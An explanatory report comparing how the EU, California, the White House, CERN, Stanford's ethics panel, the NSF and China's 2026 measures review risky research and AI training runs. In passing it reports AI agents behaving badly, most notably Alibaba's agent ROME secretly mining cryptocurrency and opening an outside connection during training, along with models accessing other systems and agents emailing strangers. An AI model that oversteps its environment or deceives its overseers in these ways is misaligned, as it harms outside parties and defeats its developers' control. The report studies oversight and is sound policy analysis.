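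Developers of general-purpose models have duties under the EU's AI Act, such as documenting how they trained the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the threshold.

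The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Because a company buys or reserves computing for a large run well in advance, it may have to give notice before the run is over. The notice is not a request for permission, since the Commission has no general procedure for approving training, though it can fine a company and can restrict or recall a model on the market. If a company trained a model purely for its own research and never offered it to anyone, it could probably rely on the exclusions altogether.

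SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by covering developers' internal use of their own models. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

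The duty could apply to the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but may not include a weakness that researchers find during a supervised test and keep secret.

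An incident like ROME's might also not have to be reported under the law, even at a company it covers. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Secretly mining cryptocurrency might be deceptive, but it would be hard to argue that it shows such a risk.

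Federal measures are voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI so that officials could understand the security implications before release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By then the company has finished most of the training, during which an agent like ROME could already have gotten out.

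The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, does mention training. According to Mascellino's summary, it has four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls should also keep models from accessing other systems in unintended ways, as several did during tests. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent auditor should assess them, and a board committee should oversee the arrangement.

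Until December 3, the signatories, who include Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

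An auditor who finds that a company's controls don't work could embarrass the company, and the board committee could order changes. But the company hires the auditor, and the Accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called the Accord morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. Several bills and proposals would instead require approval before some models are trained or released.

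### The collider that had no subjects

The same gap exists in physics. The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer underground ring near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Either would have harmed everyone alive, as bystanders to the experiment. But the experiment used protons, not people or animals, so research ethics rules did not require a committee to consider the danger.

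CERN, the European organization that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), arranged its own safety review. It published a first study in 2003 and later asked five physicists, four from its own staff, to update it. Their 2008 report relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, which are particles from space. These have struck the Earth for billions of years, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce, and have not destroyed it.

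This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers can see that many of these stars have survived for a very long time. Mangano also worked on CERN's report, which a committee of scientists from outside CERN's staff examined and endorsed.

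Opponents of the LHC tried to get a court to intervene. One group sued in Hawaii because the United States had helped pay for the collider, but the judge dismissed the case in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused to order a delay. French authorities supervised the LHC's radiation safety, as they would for other large accelerators, but no regulator oversaw the hazard that frightened people.

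The philosophers Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, with Rafaela Hillerbrand, raised a subtler objection in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that their argument contains a mistake may matter more than the number they calculated:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

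Suppose a sound argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and the risk in that case is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, about a hundred times the official figure. These numbers are only an illustration, and the objection gives no reason to think the LHC was dangerous, but it is a reason to want several independent arguments and reviewers who did not write the first one. CERN had some of both, since it used different kinds of stars as well as the Earth, and outside scientists checked the work.

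CERN reviewed the collider's safety voluntarily and chose the reviewers itself, as AI companies do now. But CERN had advantages that the companies lack. It was building one machine over many years, its member governments could have stopped it, and it could publish the whole argument for any physicist to check. Similar collisions had also occurred many times in nature. Large language models have no such natural precedent, so a safety case for a training run has to rest on tests of the model and its surroundings, much of which the company keeps secret. OpenAI concedes that it would be hard to make such a case as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody planned.

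## Stanford's review of risks to society

Stanford University has had a standing review for AI research, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), since 2020, whereas CERN arranged its safety review for a single machine. In the ESR, a faculty panel checks grant proposals for risks to society before the researchers receive any money.

The idea began with a rejected grant application, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. In an email about the application, Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, remarked that IRBs consider risks to human subjects but not to society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, saw that AI researchers need funding even when they don't need an IRB's approval. He and the political scientist Margaret Levi took the idea to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which gives research grants across the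 university. HAI's leaders introduced them to the bioethicist David Magnus, who joined the project, and HAI agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed the review.

An application for funding triggers the review. The panel sees every proposal that HAI wants to fund, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether a study has a human subject or whether a sequence in a file counts as a biological agent. But the panel also has to read many harmless proposals. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that having staff or junior researchers sort the proposals first could cut the faculty's reading by about half.

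### One proposal, from statement to payment

Bernstein and colleagues describe how one proposal went through the review in the first year. Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering had applied for a seed grant, a small award for early work, to develop a noninvasive way to sense stress in people at work.

The researchers submitted an ESR statement, which is usually about a page long, with their proposal. Applicants must describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also give a general principle for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows it. The stress researchers recognized that oppressive employers or repressive governments might use the technology for surveillance. They promised to take privacy seriously but offered no principle or design feature.

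HAI judged the scientific merit of all the applications and sent those it wanted to fund to a review panel, which had faculty from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science and philosophy. At least two panelists read each proposal, one a specialist in the broad field and another with a different perspective. They wrote comments and rated their concern from 1 to 5, a score the researchers never see. The panel then met to discuss the most worrying proposals.

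The panelists asked the stress team for specific design features, and one pointed the team to earlier work on giving participants the data that sensors collect about them. After meeting one of the review's chairs, the team wrote a reply about protecting data, but it still didn't cover what might happen once a company sold the technology. Finally, the team promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this enough for the level of risk and recommended the grant, so HAI could release the money. The exchange normally takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

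The stress team's promise was modest, since an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore a paragraph about privacy in an academic paper. Another team, planning an AI tutor, accepted a firmer constraint. When the panel asked whether the software would replace teachers, the team committed to designing it assuming a teacher is in the room.

### What the panel cannot do

The panel can't refuse a grant. According to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, the panel makes a recommendation, and HAI's leaders decide if it and the researchers cannot agree. Of the 16 researchers interviewed for the first-year evaluation, 11 thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of these wanted it to try persuasion first. One medical researcher doubted that a board should have much authority if it suffers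 no consequences when a project it approved causes harm.

Researchers can also look for funding elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues give this as a reason the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, but it also means a determined team can avoid the review.

The panel has little power over a project once HAI has paid. The panel's founders planned to revisit each team's commitments through annual grant reports. The final report requested in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the latest call for proposals, covers findings, impact, future plans and publications, but not whether the team kept its commitments to the panel.

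The ESR's most important limit for agent experiments is that its instructions cover only risks that arise after the research is complete, and assign risks that arise during the research to the IRB. This division works well for the stress sensor, because an IRB can protect the volunteers who wear it and the ESR can consider the employees who might have to wear it later. But if a team tests an agent on a live network without human subjects and the agent damages a stranger's server, the harm occurs during the research. The instructions therefore leave it to the IRB, which has no subject to protect. A panelist might still ask about the stranger, but the form does not prompt the researchers to do so.

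### Evidence from the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals for more discussion, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues also compared the risks that researchers raised in their statements with those that panelists added. The table shows how many of the 35 seed proposals each main theme appeared in.

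| Theme | Raised by researchers | Added by panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Including affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Errors by the tool or its user | 2 | 4 |

In 26 of the 35 proposals, panelists found at least one issue that the researchers' short statements had not mentioned. This is probably the best evidence for the review, because it does not depend on what researchers say about their own projects. It doesn't show that the issues were serious, or that pointing them out prevented any harm.

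The other evidence comes from the interviews and from a survey of the lead researchers on the seed grants, who answered for 23 of the 35 projects. Everyone who responded was willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whose proposals the panel had not sent back would do so only if HAI required it. Of all respondents, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is compatible with a minority or a large majority.

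Only four interviewees could name a specific change. One engineer, whose project concerned well-being in buildings, said the panel's strong reaction might lead the team to make privacy its main research question. Six others expected changes later because their projects had barely begun.

These are researchers' own reports, and the evaluation had no comparison group of projects that skipped the review, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The evaluators had no record of the researchers' earlier attitudes, and a few applicants said they had chosen the grant program partly because of the ESR, so they may have been unusually receptive. The people who created the review also led the evaluation, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews.

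Nobody has measured how much harm the review prevents. That would be difficult because harm, such as an employer misusing a stress sensor, might come years after the grant. A more practical test would be to give panel feedback to a random half of the proposals and have independent readers compare the final research plans.

### Later figures and a chemical warning

In a submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, loss of privacy in 45%, and errors or malfunctions in 34%. These percentages reflect concerns that researchers and panelists raised and don't measure actual harm.

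One case in the submission resembles the drug-design experiment that produced thousands of potential chemical weapons. Researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While reading the sample risks in the ESR's instructions, they realized that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They offered to publicize its proper uses and monitor its use. The panel wanted stronger measures because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR. This led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

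The ESR examined this purely computational project before HAI paid out the grant, and the review gave the researchers a reason to ask for help. The case is better evidence that the review can find dangers than that it can control them, because the submission does not report what safeguards the finished tool had.

The ESR is still running. HAI's 2026 call offered about 25 seed grants of up to $75,000 each, required a one-page ESR statement, and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. Ethics requirements vary across HAI's other programs. Applicants to a program on AI and geopolitics, which HAI runs with the Hoover Institution, must write one to three paragraphs on ethics. Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants* offers researchers up to $100,000 of computing time, but its published criteria and proposal requirements include nothing about ethics. A team could apparently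 obtain computing time for a risky experiment from HAI, which pioneered ESR statements, without submitting one.

### Other checkpoints in computing

Microsoft's research ethics program, established in 2013, already considered risks to communities and societies as well as individuals. Stanford University explains that the program includes these risks in its definition of "human subjects". Review still depends on whether a study involves human subjects, but the broader definition covers many more studies. The program shows that a company can review more than the law requires, though it can also reverse a change it made voluntarily.

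Researchers in industry can also assess their own work. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) offers a template in which they estimate how likely, large, concentrated and distant each harm would be, then plan how to reduce the worst ones. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss point out in *Broadening the Ethical Scope* (2022) that voluntary tools of this kind reach only the people who choose to use them.

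In 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to reflect on their work's broader impact, but only when writing papers. They had to include a section on it, and ethics experts read the papers that technical reviewers had flagged. *Atomist or holist?* describes how the practice spread to other conferences and journals, and lists problems with the impact statements, including poor guidance and the biases of authors and referees.

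NeurIPS later replaced the compulsory section with questions in a checklist. The answers can vary considerably, even within one checklist. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to assess whether research is reproducible, gives only a one-sentence assurance that the work follows the conference's code of ethics. Its answer on societal impact is more informative, because it weighs help for overworked referees against possible damage to peer review.

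Conferences can ask ordinary referees to consider ethics, give the job to senior editors, or set up a separate committee. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) notes that with a separate committee, only its members need thorough training. But the committee sees only the papers that referees flag, and referees will miss some.

A conference committee sees only the finished paper, so even a perfect one would be too late to prevent harm done during an experiment, as with the Linux patches. Review at publication is better suited to risks that publication creates, such as the release of a dangerous dataset, which researchers can still withhold.

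The European Union reviews the ethics of research proposals before funding them. Under its Horizon 2020 program, applicants completed a checklist of ethical issues, and proposals in line for funding then had an ethics review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that staff at the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, handled the apparently simple cases. Two or more independent experts screened the others, and serious or complex ones could get a deeper assessment.

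The current program, Horizon Europe, also asks applicants about AI. This question works somewhat like a material-based trigger, since it depends on the technology a project uses rather than the people it studies. The European system can also have more force than Stanford's. *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that for projects with complex ethical issues, the precautions researchers promise the ERC become part of the grant contract.

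### Section 10343

Congress tried to bring something similar to the NSF, which funds research across American science and engineering. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the agency's director until August 9, 2024 to require ethical and societal considerations in funding proposals "where such considerations are applicable". Applicants could discuss foreseeable risks to society, including those from products that the research might make possible. Under the text published by GovInfo, the director must also consider these issues in award decisions, but only as the director thinks necessary. The director is also to encourage grant recipients to update their assessments every year, according to FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 19052*.

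The deadline passed in August 2024. Eighteen days later, NSF published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) to ask the public how to carry out the law.

The NSF received conflicting advice. The ESR's organizers suggested having applicants add possible harms to the statement of benefits to society that they already write. They thought adding one or two reviewers to the existing panels might take less time than creating a separate process. FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, wanted a uniform process outside the scientific review, because the NSF chooses its reviewers for their knowledge of a field, and they may know little about ethics or security. FASEB's proposal is closer to Stanford's practice, in which a separate panel reads the proposals after HAI has judged their merit. The ESR's organizers probably suggested using the existing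 panels because a separate one would be hard to run for an agency as large as the NSF.

The NSF amended its proposal guide in December 2025 and released a draft replacement in June 2026. NSF's list of the draft's key changes includes updates to reflect statutes and executive orders, but does not mention ethical and societal considerations. The draft expands researchers' ethics training, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*, but the additions concern security matters such as export controls. Comments closed on August 24, according to Neely (2026) in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*. Two years after Congress's deadline, the requirement had apparently not taken effect.

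### Whether the risks are too speculative

Critics can object that a panel cannot reliably predict how society will use a piece of research. Some of the Stanford engineers made versions of this argument in interviews. One thought a board should stop research only for very strong reasons, such as evidence that it is already harming people. Another argued that an ethically worrying subject may be especially important to study.

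The ESR's organizers agree that almost any action could cause some harm and that worrying about overreach is reasonable. They reply that ignoring risks to society would be wrong, and that the panel looks for plausible risks and asks for reasonable precautions rather than trying to eliminate risk. In the first year, many applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organizers changed the instructions so that applicants also had to say what they would do about the risk.

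This is a good reply when a precaution takes little effort. A panel doesn't need to know the exact chance that an employer will misuse a stress sensor before asking the team to keep the data on the wearer's device. A mistaken question also does little damage. Panelists once asked how a team studying sea levels would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living near an ice sheet did not expose those communities to more sea level rise than others, and the panel dropped the matter.

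The reply is weaker if the panel wants to stop a project, because the panel then has to judge how likely and how serious the harm would be, and the ESR has no agreed method for doing so. Some researchers complained that the comments didn't show how much each problem mattered. The organizers have not tested whether different panelists would raise the same concerns about the same proposal.

Some risks from computational research are less speculative than others. Drug-design software has already proposed known nerve agents, so concern about misuse of a toxicity predictor has some basis in evidence. AI agents have also accessed outside systems during tests. A panel that asks about an agent's internet access is responding to recorded incidents, and it can check the answer more easily than a forecast about jobs or inequality.

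Other critics would give the task to IRBs. Waeiss and colleagues reply that IRBs already have too much work and too little training, and that researchers may stop thinking about ethics if they can leave it to a committee. They would rather reward responsible conduct through promotion and extra grant money. Yet the ESR's founders made their review compulsory because voluntary measures don't reach people who aren't interested. Either approach would be hard to scale up. Magnus pointed out that reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 4,000, and Waeiss and colleagues fear that a larger process could become a routine checklist.

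None of these funders' reviews covers a training run that a company pays for itself. The grants the ESR had reviewed by late 2024 totaled about a seventh of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and xAI did not need a grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff. For a large training run, the obvious choice would be computing time. But the company would be both the funder and the researcher, so it could release the resources regardless of what its panel recommended.

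## China's ethics review of AI research

Unlike Stanford's panel, China's ethics review rules can apply to a company that pays for its own training runs. Since December 2023, research in China that might cause certain kinds of harm has needed an ethics committee's approval, whoever pays for it and even if it has no human or animal subjects. This is the clearest example of a country requiring review because of a study's risks, and in 2026 China added more detailed rules of this kind for AI.

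### Review without a subject

In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, including one that is part of the Central Military Commission, issued trial measures on research ethics. The Central Science and Technology Commission had approved the measures, according to the official notice.

Article 2 lists the work that needs review. It starts with research on people or their data and research on laboratory animals, which American committees also review. Article 2(3) has no American counterpart. It covers work that does "not directly involve human beings or laboratory animals but may pose ethical risks" to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The quotation is from *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), the English translation by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University.

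Some of the experiments that fell outside review elsewhere would probably need it under this article. Software that designs nerve agents is a risk to life and health even if nobody makes the molecules. Bad code in the Linux kernel could disrupt public order, so a committee considering the flawed patches would not have to decide whether the maintainers were human subjects.

The 2023 measures require a further review by outside experts for seven kinds of research. Four are biological or medical, such as creating new species and testing brain implants on patients. The other three concern software and reappear in the rules for AI.

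### From application to decision

On March 20, 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other agencies adopted trial measures specifically for AI. The measures became public in early April and apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity or to any of the interests in Article 2(3). Because they cover development as well as research, a company can't avoid them by arguing that it is only making a product.

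Suppose an engineer at a private company in Hangzhou wants to build an AI companion for old people who live alone. She applies to her company's AI ethics committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in AI, ethics and law, and people from outside the company.

It is less clear whether her company must have such a committee. The relevant article of the rules refers back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only if an organization's research involves ethically sensitive areas. However, Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with a full English translation, says that every organization developing AI needs one. The review is compulsory either way. If the company has no suitable committee, the engineer must apply to an outside service center supervised by the government, as must a researcher with no employer.

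The researcher's application includes a plan that explains the algorithm, the sources of data and funding, the tests, and the expected product and users. The researcher must also assess the ethical risks, say how she will monitor and control them, and promise in writing to follow the rules.

An August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), would have required applicants to assess risks from "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final text mentions only the technology's expected application. The engineer must therefore consider whether lonely users could become dependent on the companion, but she could leave out the risk that a scammer would use it to win an old man's trust. The committee may still ask about this risk, since it has to weigh the project's risks against its benefits.

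At least five members attend the meeting. They concentrate on six matters:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the data and design are reasonable and guard against bias and "algorithmic exploitation", such as software that drives delivery workers too hard.
- **Control:** whether the system can cope with unexpected conditions, and whether users can step in.
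- **Transparency:** whether the developer discloses the system's purpose, workings and risks.
- **Accountability:** whether logs would let someone trace a fault to its source, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the project protects personal data.

The question about social value lets the committee consider more than an IRB can. The committee may ask whether the companion would leave its users more isolated in ten years, the kind of long-range effect that American boards must disregard.

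The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. The Chinese text, reproduced by the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, requires this second review, while Geopolitechs' translation has the less strict "approval after modification". If the committee refuses, the engineer has three working days to appeal, but only to the same committee.

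After approval, the engineer must report any change in the risks. The committee generally checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it. Two committee members can handle reviews of projects no riskier than daily life, minor changes to approved plans, and routine checks. If they disagree or have doubts, the case goes to a full meeting.

### The second review

Three kinds of AI development also need review by a panel of outside experts:

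- systems that integrate people with machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion or steer "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

The engineer's companion might belong to the first kind because it is meant to affect how people feel. But the measures don't define "human–machine integration", and the term could mean only devices joined to the body, such as brain implants.

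If the companion is on the list, her company's own committee must first approve the project, and the company then applies to the provincial authorities. Companies owned by the central government apply to a ministry instead. The panel has at least five experts from related fields as well as specialists in ethics and law, and members of the company's committee may not sit on it. It has 30 days to check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of the panel must agree. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion and checks the project at least every six months.

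The panel builds on an earlier review, and its instructions may favor approval. The 2023 measures require the experts to consider the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science, which a panel could take as a reason not to hold back a leading company.

Article 26 lets companies skip expert review for an AI activity that already needs registration, filing or a license under other rules, if those rules make ethical compliance a condition of approval or part of the supervision. In its official explanation of the measures, MIIT describes this as a way to lighten companies' workload.

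The exception could be large. Companies must already file recommendation and synthetic-media algorithms that can influence opinion or mobilize society, according to an April 2026 overview of Chinese AI regulation by Han Kun Law Offices. The second item on the expert list has nearly the same wording. If regulators decide that these filings cover ethics, few public chatbots may reach a panel.

The check may also come later, when the model is nearly finished, because the filing rules concern services offered to the public. Geopolitechs reports that companies must include proof of ethics review in their filings, but the measures contain no such requirement. Article 26 does not excuse a company from its own committee's review.

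### A training run and an agent experiment

The table applies the 2026 measures to six studies. Few if any committee decisions are public, so the answers rest on the wording alone.

| Study | Committee review | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a finished model on 1,000 mathematics problems | Probably not needed | No |
| Training a large chatbot for the public | Probably needed | Needed if it can sway opinion, unless Article 26 applies |
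| Training a model to find security flaws, for internal use only | Probably needed | Unclear |
| Training a coding agent in a closed test environment | Depends on the developer's assessment | Probably not |
| Letting an agent email strangers | Depends on the developer's assessment | Probably not |
| Developing software that drives ambulances by itself | Needed | Needed |

xAI's training run for Grok 4 fell outside review by American committees because the company used its own money, involved no human subjects and aimed to make a product. None of these features would exempt a similar run by a private company in Beijing. The measures apply only to activities in mainland China, so a company might avoid them by doing the work in another country. They contain no rule for work done by staff in Beijing on computers in Malaysia.

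The main uncertainty is whether the run "may pose ethical risks". The word "may" sets a low bar, and a company that knows its models can help hackers would struggle to deny that its next model might threaten public order. But the company makes the first assessment. Under the 2023 measures, which fill any gaps in the AI rules, the people running a project assess its risks using a method their own committee wrote, and apply for review if they find that the project falls within Article 2. Neither set of measures expressly requires anyone outside the company to check a finding of no risk, although anyone may report a suspected violation. By contrast, the American policy on high-risk biology provides for audits of such findings.

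If the company does apply, its committee must judge a model that does not exist yet, as people writing a safety framework must. The duty to report new risks helps with this. If a Chinese company found early signs of dangerous hacking skills, as OpenAI did with Astra, the project's leader would have to tell the committee, which could stop the run. A yearly check would be much less useful, since the training might be over by then.

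The committee would have little guidance on what to look for. The six matters do not mention theft of a model's weights or help with building weapons, though both could count among the project's risks. The list for expert review has a similar gap. A model that finds weaknesses in cryptography and is tested only inside the company neither steers opinion nor merges with a human user. It might count as a highly autonomous system for a risky setting, but that description better fits something like a self-driving ambulance.

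The measures also don't say how much work counts as one "activity". Since the application covers the product and its expected users, a company could plausibly apply once for a new model and all the experiments used to develop it. This would keep the number of cases manageable, but the committee might never hear about a risky test during the project.

Alibaba's coding agent ROME is a harder case. During training, it mined cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Only the 2023 measures were in force when the researchers published their account in 2025. Because programming exercises in a closed test environment look harmless, the team could reasonably have concluded beforehand that no review was necessary. The risk clearly changed once the agent reached outside that environment. If the project had already been under review, its leader would have had to inform the committee.

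The 2026 measures would suit such a case better if the team did apply for review. The team would have to submit plans for monitoring and emergencies, and the committee could ask why the exercises needed an outside connection. It would also ask about logs, which helped Alibaba trace the problem to the agent.

For experiments on a live network, the Chinese approach has a clear advantage over the Common Rule, because a stranger's interests count whether or not she is a research subject. An agent that sends hundreds of unwanted emails, as those in the AI Village did, is still a borderline case, because the harm to each recipient is small and hard to describe as a threat to human dignity or public order. If the researchers thought there was any such risk, two committee members could review the application under the simplified procedure.

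The Zurich experiment on Reddit would be easier to classify because it recorded how people responded. The 2023 measures would cover it as research on human participants. If the researchers were also developing a system to change political opinions, they might also need review by the expert panel.

### The 2026 pilot

In May 2026 MIIT announced a pilot program to find out how the measures work in practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the program took place in provinces that already had national pilot zones for AI, and lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards organizations, describes the schedule in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*.

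Each province nominated one or two cities, and the program was to run from June 1 to November 30. The cities were to help set up committees and service centers, review real projects, and turn what they learned into technical standards. The ministry wanted more than five standards and a database of cases in which AI had raised ethical risks. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews during the six months. This low target suggests that the ministry did not expect many projects to reach the panels.

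On August 26, Vice Minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that several cities were carrying out ethics reviews, but the *Chengdu Economic Daily* report of his remarks gives no figures. News coverage through early December contains no results from the pilot, no count of projects that committees approved or refused, and no mention of penalties.

The government should have some data on ethics reviews, because institutions must register their committees and any projects on the expert list on a national platform and report on them every year by March 31. But the measures don't require institutions to publish their decisions, so public evidence can't show whether a Chinese committee has ever stopped a training run. In contrast, American institutions that follow the NIH Guidelines must now post the minutes of their biosafety committees.

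The pilot's final reports may not fill this gap. According to SESEC, cities that do well will receive recognition, publicity and preferential funding. These rewards give cities a reason to set up committees and finish reviews, but also to present the results favorably.

### Who judges, and by what standard

Chinese commentators in state and business media have mostly welcomed the measures. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), calls them an important extension and refinement of China's existing system. Wu Qi of the Pangoal Institution, a Beijing think tank, says in Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* that they move AI governance from principles to institutional oversight. Geopolitechs compares the process to the regulation of medicines, because a project needs approval before it starts and remains under review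 afterward.

The comparison with medicines is accurate about the procedure but overstates the reviewers' independence. A drug regulator is independent of the drug's maker. An AI company appoints and pays its own ethics committee, although the measures require the company to ensure that the committee can work independently. American universities also run their own IRBs, but a university seldom depends on a single study as heavily as an AI company may depend on its next model. The service centers are more independent of the companies, and the final measures, unlike the 2025 draft, bar a center from conducting both the ordinary review and the expert review of the same project.

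Enforcement is also less direct than for medicines. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out that the measures have no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Starting a project without the required approval violates the 2023 measures, but the institution itself is mainly responsible for investigating. If the institution is a suspect, a higher authority investigates instead.

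Commentators disagree about how specific the criteria are. Geopolitechs calls the six matters an "operationalized indicator system", while SESEC finds the categories for expert review broader and more principle-based than the European Union's formal risk classes. SESEC's description seems closer to the text, which includes controllability as a criterion but gives no test for it. MIIT acknowledges in its explanation that companies lack technical tools and adequate standards for this work.

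Specialized guidance could supply some of the missing detail. In August 2026, a subcommittee of China's national ethics commission issued guidance for research on AI that interprets medical scans. 刘 (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, reports that the guidance covers basic work on algorithms as well as clinical trials. Under the guidance, researchers should measure how often a system misses disease or raises false alarms, and confirm the results across different machines, hospitals and patient groups, all of which a committee can check. Similar guidance would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

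Ethics committees need expertise to apply even good criteria. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says in 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that committees vary widely in ability, and that those without the right expertise should at least hire independent advisers. He also warns that researchers may follow an approved plan in their paperwork but not in practice. He was speaking about medical research, where China has more experience with ethics review, so AI committees may well struggle more.

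One response is to use AI for part of the review. In July 2026, developers presented a new version of Yijian at a conference in Shanghai. The system helps with ethics review and now covers AI projects, mainly in medicine. Wang Guoyu, an ethicist quoted in a report from the state broadcaster CCTV that Qianlong republished, hopes it will also help developing countries. Such a tool could sort routine applications, but there is no published evidence of how often it misses a serious risk.

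The most serious objection is that the Chinese government counts threats to its political order as risks. According to CSET's introduction to the 2025 draft, committees must confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". The final measures keep public order among the interests to protect and refer models that can sway opinion to the expert panels. A committee could use the same wording to stop a model that helps people attack a power grid and one that lets them criticize an official.

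Concern about persuasion extends beyond politics, since a company could use a system like the one in the Zurich experiment to deceive voters or customers anywhere. A narrower rule could cover deception or hidden manipulation without covering everything that influences opinion. The Chinese text does not make this distinction, and government departments organize the panels that apply the text.

A country could adopt the risk-based trigger without its political content by replacing "public order" with particular harms, such as deaths or damage to essential services. But such a list would leave out dangers that its drafters had not imagined, which the broad wording of Article 2(3) can cover.

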